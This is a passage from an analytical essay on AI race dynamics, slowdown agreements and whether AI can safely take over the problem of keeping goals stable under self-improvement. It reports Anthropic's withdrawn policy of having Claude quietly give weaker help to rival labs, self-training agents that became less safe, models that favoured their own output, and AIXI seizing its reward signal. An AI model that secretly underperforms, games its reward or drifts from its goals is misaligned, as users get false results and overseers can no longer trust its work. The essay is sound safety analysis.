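A developer with a lead can use it to make time for checks. Suppose the careful company starts six months ahead and is 23% slower than its rival. The rival gains almost a quarter of a month every month, so it catches up after about 26 months. If the careful company is past the most dangerous changes by then, its caution has not set it back in any way that matters.

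But the company has to know how large its lead is, and outsiders often haven't seen a company's best models. METR's estimate for Anthropic relied on several unreleased models, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the redactions frustrated critics, who already doubted that METR could act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

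Anthropic's reason for secrecy is consistent with a fear of being overtaken, and in Armstrong's model secrecy can make a race safer. But secrecy also prevents other developers from confirming that the leader is using its lead to be cautious, so they may conclude that it is simply racing.

A developer with a lead can also be tempted to keep extending it. Anthropic plans to make its AI harder to steal, and to monitor everything that happens inside its own AI development, by the time two years of progress happen in one. According to Rodriguez, the company did not think it had reached that threshold in August 2026. METR's estimate for October is about that rate. A threshold like this is useful only if the company is willing to slow down if it gets there before the safeguards are ready.

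### Slowing down together

If every developer accepted the same delay, none would fall behind because of it. In 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on all leading laboratories to join a voluntary global slowdown. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call. President Trump and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia opposed it.

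An agreement among competitors to hold back a product can look like an antitrust violation. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work did not have to wait for one. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press reported the suit in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. The suit gives companies a reason to be careful about what they promise one another, whatever the courts decide.

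A waiver would make an agreement legal but would not enforce it. Each company would still gain by continuing the work in secret, and outsiders would find that hard to detect. One proposal is to publish a measure of progress that others can follow. thezvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI released figures for the perplexity of its base models over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so it falls as models improve. OpenAI also wants the law to require AI companies to track and report signs of recursive self-improvement.

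Such figures help the parties to an agreement catch anyone who breaks it, but Armstrong's model suggests that without an agreement they may push companies to take more risks, because each company can see from them exactly how far behind it is. It would therefore make sense to negotiate the reporting and the slowdown together.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi reports that in November 2026 Christiano called for a pause until alignment and security were in much better shape. He was on OpenAI's board by then, though Mother Jones notes that he was speaking in a personal capacity. This is consistent with his 2014 post, in which he doubted that stable self-improvement needed its own research programme but did not doubt that AI in general could be dangerous.

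### Restricting self-improvement

#### Limits on what models will help with

A company with the best model can also refuse to let others use it for AI research. In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had limited how well Claude Fable 5 would help develop rival frontier models, including the systems that train them. Willison quotes the company's explanation that this would avoid speeding up those "most willing to violate" its terms of service. Users would not have been able to see the limits, because Claude would still answer but do the work less well. Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

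This policy addresses the race directly, because it slows competitors without slowing the developer that imposes it. But a researcher who gets worse answers without knowing it may draw false conclusions, including about safety. Anthropic withdrew the policy after widespread protests from researchers. The limits also would not have slowed companies with strong models of their own, the competitors most likely to overtake a careful leader.

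The AI researcher Jeremy Howard objected that Anthropic was restricting the wrong party. He argued that a company that wants to slow down recursive self-improvement should stop using its own best model for frontier research and let everyone else use it. In his view, the frontier would by definition not advance, and no company would gain a dangerous amount of power. Howard does not want AI to slow down himself; he was describing what he thought Anthropic's stated beliefs implied.

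His proposal would spread power more evenly, but the best models would probably keep improving. A company in second place could use the leader's model to build a better one. It would then become the leader and have to stop, while the old leader would be free to start again.

#### A ban

A law could apply to every developer in a country, including those that would never join a voluntary agreement. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026, but it has not become law. Reason magazine reported in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that Casar had since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

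Such a ban would need to define self-improvement, and the companies' definitions differ widely. OpenAI uses the term for any process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI. A law that adopted this definition would prohibit what the leading companies already do every day. Anthropic's definition requires full autonomy, so a company might avoid the ban by having an employee approve each step, even if the employee understood very little of what they approved.

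Neither definition distinguishes changes that preserve an AI's goal from changes that do not, so a ban would stop careful developers as well as careless ones. That may be justified if nobody can yet tell the two kinds of change apart. But a US law would leave foreign developers free to continue, and if they were less careful, less careful developers would get ahead, which is the concern behind the efficiency-loss argument. The ban would work much better as part of an international agreement.

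### Whether earlier research would shorten the delay

The efficiency-loss argument was originally a reason to do research early. If people worked out in advance how to verify that a successor has the right goal, careful developers would have less to do when the race was close. Suppose, in Armstrong's model, that new methods halve the speed a team gives up for each unit of safety. The highest level of safety the leader can choose without losing the race then doubles, from Δ/e to 2Δ/e. In the earlier example, where the lead (Δ) was 0.2 and enmity (e) was 1, the chance of a safe AI rises from 20% to 40%.

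The benefit is the same if both teams use the methods, so it doesn't depend on secrecy. But the methods don't help when the teams are exactly level, because safety is then zero even if it would slow them down only slightly. Research that made safety possible without any loss of speed would end the conflict between caution and competition, but nobody has suggested how to do this for changes of goal.

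Formal verification shows that early work can save time later in ways its inventors did not plan. Metz notes that Leonardo de Moura created Lean more than a decade ago for human programmers. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and AI systems now use it to prove theorems and verify code. If nobody had built such tools, companies would have had to develop them while competing with each other.

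MIRI's research on the Löbian obstacle has not saved time in this way, because a separate program checks Claude's proofs, and a fixed checker avoids the obstacle. A careful developer would instead lose time deciding what the program should check for.

Research on that question would help a careful developer more than research on finding proofs faster, which AI companies have strong commercial reasons to do anyway. Customers aren't asking for a computer-checkable definition of "still has the goal of keeping clinics in stock". Work started early may be wasted, because such a definition may depend on how the AI represents its goal, and a method designed for readable code may be useless for a neural network. Christiano thought a human-level AI could do this work when developers needed it. If so, starting early would save only the time the AI would have taken.

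## Whether the problem can be left until AI can solve it

Christiano expected little from early work on stable self-improvement, for two reasons. He thought that people making AI more capable would probably solve the problem along the way, and that if they didn't, developers could hand it to a human-level AI.

### Solving the problem as a by-product

In the 2013 discussion under *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Steinhardt said he thought most of the issues MIRI was studying were "prerequisites for any sort of AI, not just friendly AI". He expected researchers to solve them as a by-product of work on problems he considered more fundamental. He was not highly confident of this, and he thought it reasonable for MIRI to continue because a field benefits when researchers with different intuitions pursue their own programmes.

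Another participant, apparently Christiano, thought a weaker claim was very likely, that MIRI's results would be either necessary for any AI or useless for any AI. He still saw some value in getting them early. They might give people a rough picture of human-level AI and more time to consider the consequences, although nobody would know yet which ideas would matter.

This either-or leaves out the case that MIRI cared about most, where a method for checking that an AI keeps its goals is unnecessary for building the AI but necessary for making it safe. A defender of the draft pointed out that nobody had said one must solve the Löbian obstacle to build a general AI, only to build one that modifies itself and stays friendly. For example, a company could build a delivery planner that rewrites itself without having any way to tell whether the new version still aims to keep clinics in stock.

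Yudkowsky's side had conceded that the problem might be solved as a by-product of other work. It defended the work on the grounds that a precisely stated difficulty is rare and valuable, because researchers learn more by checking whether a proof works than by arguing in words. The draft spends four chapters on the Löbian obstacle before it turns to agents that reason with probabilities and have limited computing power. Yudkowsky's side argued that readers would have understood those harder problems much less well without the earlier mathematics.

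#### Thirteen years later

AI systems now do much work that used to require skilled people. Developers built them by training neural networks, without first working out how an agent can justifiably trust its own reasoning. Claude, for example, writes most of Anthropic's code without a solution to the Löbian obstacle. One can read this history in two ways.

The problem may never arise if AI speeds up its own development through many separate services, as a 2019 report from the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, predicted. The services would perform tasks, including developing new services. The report contrasted this with self-improvement inside a single opaque agent. With separate services, no system would ever have to decide whether to replace itself, and the people who put the services together would still decide what to trust.

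On the other reading, developers have only postponed the problem. People still choose how to train the next model and whether to release it, so hardly anyone has given today's models the task of choosing a successor. That is the main reason these models have not failed at it. The services described in the 2019 report would still leave the problem unsolved if one of them designed the others and people could no longer understand its designs.

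The two readings differ on what will happen when companies hand over more of the choice. If the problem was never there, models that do research well should also pick successors that keep their goals, without special effort. *Research agenda: Supervising AIs Improving AIs* proposes testing this on a small scale, by tracking how a language model's behaviour drifts over rounds of self-training and building benchmarks for how stably a model can modify itself this way.

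Steinhardt's prediction has not come true for the Löbian obstacle. Developers built capable AI without needing to solve it, and their work did not produce a solution. The obstacle may never have mattered for practical AI, but the evidence on goals better fits the view that the problem has been postponed. Greater capability has not brought a reliable way to check a successor's goals. In experiments by Shao and colleagues, agents that trained themselves became less safe, and METR's reviewers were not convinced that Anthropic would notice a misaligned model.

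### Which ability arrives first

In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, Christiano argues for delegating the problem to AI, because an AI that reasons as well as people do is also as good as they are at judging how reliable a system is and at engineering a very reliable one. It could therefore work out, when needed, anything people could work out in advance. The remaining question is how much a head start would help.

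A commenter on the post objected that AI might do most of the design work before it could reason as well as people about everything. The commenter imagined a machine specialized in mathematics and computer science that was better than people at both, or changed too fast for them to help. It could improve itself but might not weigh the risks as its developers would want. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had called this a "competence gap" in private correspondence.

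Someone who appears to be Yudkowsky replied, agreeing that this was the main issue and describing when early work would be pointless. The AI would have to be as clever as all the mathematicians who could have worked on the problem, and faster. It would have to reach that level without improving itself. It would also need to be friendly already, with settled preferences about which decision framework should govern any method it invented.

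Developers in late 2026 have come close to meeting the conditions about mathematical ability and speed. They are moving further from meeting the condition about self-improvement, since models already do much of the work on their successors. Willison describes a chart, apparently of OpenAI's own use of AI, that shows daily spending per researcher rising from about $150 in July 2026 to roughly $600 by late August. METR's reviewers could not establish whether the models are friendly enough.

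Christiano answered that the gap that matters is between an AI's ability to design a powerful AI and its ability to design one that does what it wants. He did not think designing the second kind was a super-hard problem for developers who had already built one AI that does what they want. He would be surprised if an AI could tell which other AIs would be effective but could not understand its own effectiveness, because the new systems would be similar to it and use the same insights. The worrying case would be an AI that understands why it is capable but not why it is motivated to do the right things, even though it wants to know and people who do understand can explain it.

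That reply depends on someone understanding why the AI is aligned. If a planner's goal is written into its code, an engineer can point to the line, but nobody can do this for a large neural network. Its developers may know only that a certain kind of training has produced good behaviour so far. They can pass on the training method, but it may not work for a more capable model. Christiano's argument is therefore much stronger if developers know why their first aligned AI is aligned.

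### An AI that would rather not improve itself

If an AI becomes able to improve AI before it can ensure that the improved system keeps its goals, it may prefer to wait. Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, bases an argument on this possibility in his May 2024 paper. He first asks whether an AI would find it easier than people do to align a more capable system, since it would in some sense be aligning the system to itself.

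He concludes that it mostly would not. Suppose the delivery system's goal is that the clinics it supplies stay in stock, and it copies this goal into a faster planner. In the copy, "it" refers to the new planner, so the two systems compete for the same vans. The old system could avoid this by having both planners serve a single shared score. But training may have given the old system a goal that only correlated with the score, such as sending vans out promptly, and the new planner may find a different way to raise the score. To pass on its actual goal, the old system would have to find that goal in its own weights, a problem its developers have not solved.

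What the AI does then depends on the order in which it becomes able to improve itself, see the risk in doing so, and align the improved version. Salib works through all six possible orders, and the table summarizes them.

| Order in which the abilities arrive | What the AI does | Danger at first sight |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the risk, can improve itself, can align the result | Waits until it has solved alignment | Low |
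| Sees the risk, can align the result, can improve itself | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Can improve itself, sees the risk, can align the result | Improves for a while, then stops until it has solved alignment | Moderate |
| Can improve itself, can align the result, sees the risk | Improves without stopping | High |
| Can align the result, then the other two in either order | Improves as far as possible as soon as it can | High |

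He thinks the order in the top row is by far the most likely because he expects easier abilities to arrive first. Most people can follow the argument that advanced AI is dangerous, only a few can improve on the best existing systems, and nobody has solved alignment. The abilities also seem to build on each other. Aligning a more capable AI requires being able to make one, and deliberately improving a system requires understanding that it has goals and that a better system might pursue them differently.

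The dangerous rows come with some consolation. If AI could usually solve alignment before it could improve itself, alignment would have to be the easier task. People can already improve AI, so they should then be able to solve alignment soon. This assumes that the two tasks rank the same way in difficulty for people and machines, which is doubtful because current models have uneven abilities.

Salib predicted that progress would level off for a time at roughly human level, at least if AIs could decide. It has not levelled off, but the prediction is hard to test because people are still driving the improvements and models help when assigned the work. The coding agents that Zhang and colleagues studied, for example, rewrote themselves because a program instructed them to. A model's reluctance offers no protection if it still follows such instructions. Salib notes that GPT-4 could already explain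 why an AI should fear a more capable successor, but being able to explain a risk doesn't mean a model will act on it.

#### Whose goals the solution would protect

Even if an AI waits until it has solved alignment, it will have solved how to make successors serve its own goals. One critic of the argument pointed out that this gives people no protection if those goals are wrong. Salib accepts that an AI misaligned with people would align its successors to itself and then improve without limit. He hopes the pause would give people time to solve alignment first and align the existing AIs.

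The same critic thought the pause would be shortest for the worst systems. A delivery system whose goal covers only the number of deliveries can check a successor against one simple count, but a system whose goal covers everything its operators value has far more to verify. The second system would wait while the first went ahead, much as careful companies might fall behind careless ones. Another commenter doubted that the complexity of the goal makes much difference, because it is so hard to find any goal in a network and pass it on reliably. That seems right for current neural networks, though a simple goal might well be easier to preserve in an AI designed to have a readable one.

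#### Improvements without a successor

Several readers objected that an AI can become more capable without designing a new mind. People practise better ways of thinking and take medicines that sharpen attention, and they seldom fear that this will turn them into someone else. An AI could gather knowledge, buy faster processors, or train tools for particular jobs. It could also run copies of itself and delete them after each task, so none lasts long enough to drift far.

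Salib agrees that some of these changes are less risky, but thinks it is hard to be certain which ones. He expects the safer ones to bring smaller gains. He also cites Bostrom's observation that merely running a mind much faster could change its behaviour and priorities.

The objectors have good reason to expect large gains from modest changes. The agent that Zhang and colleagues built more than doubled its score on software problems without changing its language model. But changes that leave the model alone can still be harmful. In the study by Shao and colleagues, a coding agent that read its own notes on past work became far more willing to write harmful programs. A cautious AI that avoided building a successor might therefore still change its own behaviour through improvements it considered safe.

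Competition could push AIs to improve themselves even if each would prefer to wait. Salib thinks they might handle this better than people do, because they can prove what they intend by showing each other their code. That works only if each AI can find the other's goals in its code, which is again difficult when the AI is a neural network.

### How well AI does the research

Developers who delegate the problem need an AI that is good at this particular kind of research. Kinniment and colleagues' November 2026 report for METR found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimization, and were improving on tasks that are hard to score.

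Epoch AI published less encouraging results in the same month. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded their work by hand. No model reached the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. By Epoch's scoring, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of the way to that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings.

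The models Epoch tested also preferred their own output to better work by people. This matters for delegation because an AI choosing among possible successors has to recognize good judgment that differs from its own. A model with this preference might favour a successor that reasons as it does and makes the same mistakes. Epoch did not test how models choose successors, so nobody knows how large the effect would be there.

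Some alignment research produces results that people can check, such as finding a bug or writing a fast test harness, and AI is already very good at this work. There is no similar way to check a judgement about whether a year of good behaviour is evidence of a good goal. OpenAI's figures show a large increase in its documented safety and alignment work during 2026, but they measure the amount of work, not how much safer the models became. AI can therefore speed up a safety team a great deal before anyone should let it decide what counts as safe.

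### Proving theorems and stating the problem

In 2025, Demski called the AI models of the time "worse-than-useless" for research on tiling agents, because they made up proofs and tended to produce good-looking answers at the expense of correctness. He still thought modern AI could help with this research, and suspected that there was a backlog of work it could do as soon as it stopped sacrificing correctness.

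Computer-checked proofs remove most of that difficulty. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that he had found it with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and Lean's community certified it the next day, so nobody had to trust Claude's account of why the argument works.

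In MIRI's 2013 interview with Fallenstein, Muehlhauser used the Riemann hypothesis as an example while looking for precedents for research that pays off only after many intermediate insights. Richard Hamilton's work on the Poincaré conjecture, which he began in 1982, led to Grigori Perelman's proof about twenty years later, while the Riemann hypothesis remained unproven after decades of effort. But Muehlhauser noted that goal stability under self-modification was not as well defined as Fermat's or Poincaré's conjectures.

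That difference matters more now that AI can prove so much. A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a statement, but people still have to decide whether the statement means what they intended. For example, a checker would accept the proof of the theorem about UDT 1.0, but Demski and colleagues were dissatisfied with the theorem because it assumes the self-trust it was meant to explain.

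How the problem is stated also affects how hard it is. A commenter on Demski's 2024 call for helpers, *Seeking Collaborators*, thought the Löbian obstacle mattered for an AI that improves itself all the way to superintelligence, but that it made the problem much harder. The commenter preferred to assume that the top level of the learning algorithm never changes, and to look for a design in which the AI could still become very powerful. Proving that such an AI has good properties might be much easier. No proof can settle whether that assumption is a sensible simplification or leaves out the danger.

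Demski expected the research to need new concepts as well as new theorems, and compared AI's contribution to that of robots doing the heavy lifting in a job. An AI that proves theorems quickly could also help with the concepts. A researcher who proposes a definition of "still has the same goal" could have an AI search overnight for absurd consequences, and so discard bad definitions sooner. Stating the problem is now probably the harder part of the mathematical work, but researchers can test their statements much faster than they could in 2013.

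He also objected to the suggestion that tiling research was meant to let an AI solve its own alignment problem. He saw its central aim as understanding when one agent can justifiably trust another. If people knew when they could justifiably trust an AI, they would have a precise target to build towards. Developers need this knowledge before they delegate to an AI, so that they can decide whether to delegate at all.

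### Starting early or waiting for the real design

In 2013, Fallenstein accepted the risk of a dead end because she feared that waiting would leave too little time. She also told MIRI that science often advances through small problems far from the final aim. For example, psychologists who want to know how the mind works begin by training rats to press a lever for food.

The critic of the 2013 draft who wanted to wait for the real design compared designing AI to designing early bridges. An engineer could not reason out the best of trillions of combinations of shapes and materials, but discovering that a material was too weak ruled out every design that used it. The critic argued that experiments would narrow the possible AI designs in the same way, which would make safety research much easier. The critic's best guess was that the first general AI would consist of many interacting specialized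 parts, with no mathematically defined utility function.

Yudkowsky replied that useful ideas carry over from one design to another, just as programmers do not start from nothing with each new program. His example was AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, which nobody could build. It was useful because people could say exactly what was wrong with it, for instance that it might seize control of its own reward signal.

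The critic was closer to the truth about design. The leading systems are trained networks without an explicit utility function, and Demski himself has since moved away from the Löbian approach. But Yudkowsky's point about ideas has some support. Logical induction grew out of the same research, and reward tampering, which AIXI let him describe precisely, is now a practical concern for people who train models using a score. The commenter who raised the competence gap added that work on the Löbian obstacle had attracted people to the field, including Fallenstein, Soares and Weaver, which was a benefit whether or not its theorems proved useful.

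#### What a head start would save

A numerical example helps assess Christiano's intuition that early work is worth little. Suppose the problem takes 50 researcher-years, and five people could finish it in the ten years before human-level AI arrives. If AI systems can then do 100 researcher-years of such work in a year, the early work saves six months. If they can do 1,000, it saves 18 days. Six months could be decisive in a close race between developers, but 18 days probably would not be.

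This calculation assumes that the work can be divided among many AIs and that developers accept the answer as soon as they have it. The second assumption is weaker. If nobody has studied the question, people may need another year to judge the AI's answer while rivals move ahead. Early work is therefore more useful when it helps people recognize a good solution than when it only produces proofs that an AI could find in an afternoon.

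Early work also costs little by the standards of AI development. Demski had no funding when he wrote *Seeking Collaborators*, in which he asked people to join him for ten hours a week over about fifteen weeks. Christiano did other work because he thought other parts of AI safety were a better use of researchers' time, not because this research was expensive. His case is strong as long as nobody knows how to give an AI the right goal in the first place.

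### Improving AI together

Developers could also work on the problem with AI, instead of solving it alone or handing it over. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, written at Meta's AI research laboratory, Weston and Foerster (2025) propose that people and AI do the research together at every stage. They call this co-improvement and contrast it with self-improvement, which aims to remove people from the process as soon as possible.

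Weston and Foerster want developers to train AI to be a good research partner. Models became much better at coding after companies built tests and training data for it, and the two researchers expect the same approach to improve skills such as identifying a problem, designing an experiment and working out why it failed. People and AI would jointly develop safety methods and the values that a model should have. AI might even become good enough at machine learning theory to help build provably safe systems.

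They argue that this would be both faster and safer than full automation, because people and AI are currently good at different things. Epoch AI's results support them on this point, since a person can notice and correct the mistakes Epoch found, such as a model sticking with its first idea or rating its own weaker draft above a better one. People who take part in each step are also better prepared to judge the final answer than people who see it only at the end.

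But the argument for speed depends on people having something to add, and Weston and Foerster expect AI to overtake people in more and more areas. Once AI has overtaken them, a company that keeps its researchers involved will be giving up speed for safety, and will feel the same competitive pressure as any other careful developer. The paper has no experiments that compare the two approaches, so it doesn't show how soon this would happen.

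Weston and Foerster also expect successful co-improvement to end in a superintelligent system that can improve itself. People will still need to know whether that system will keep its goals. Co-improvement gives them more chances to find out along the way, provided they use the time to study that question as well as to improve the next model.
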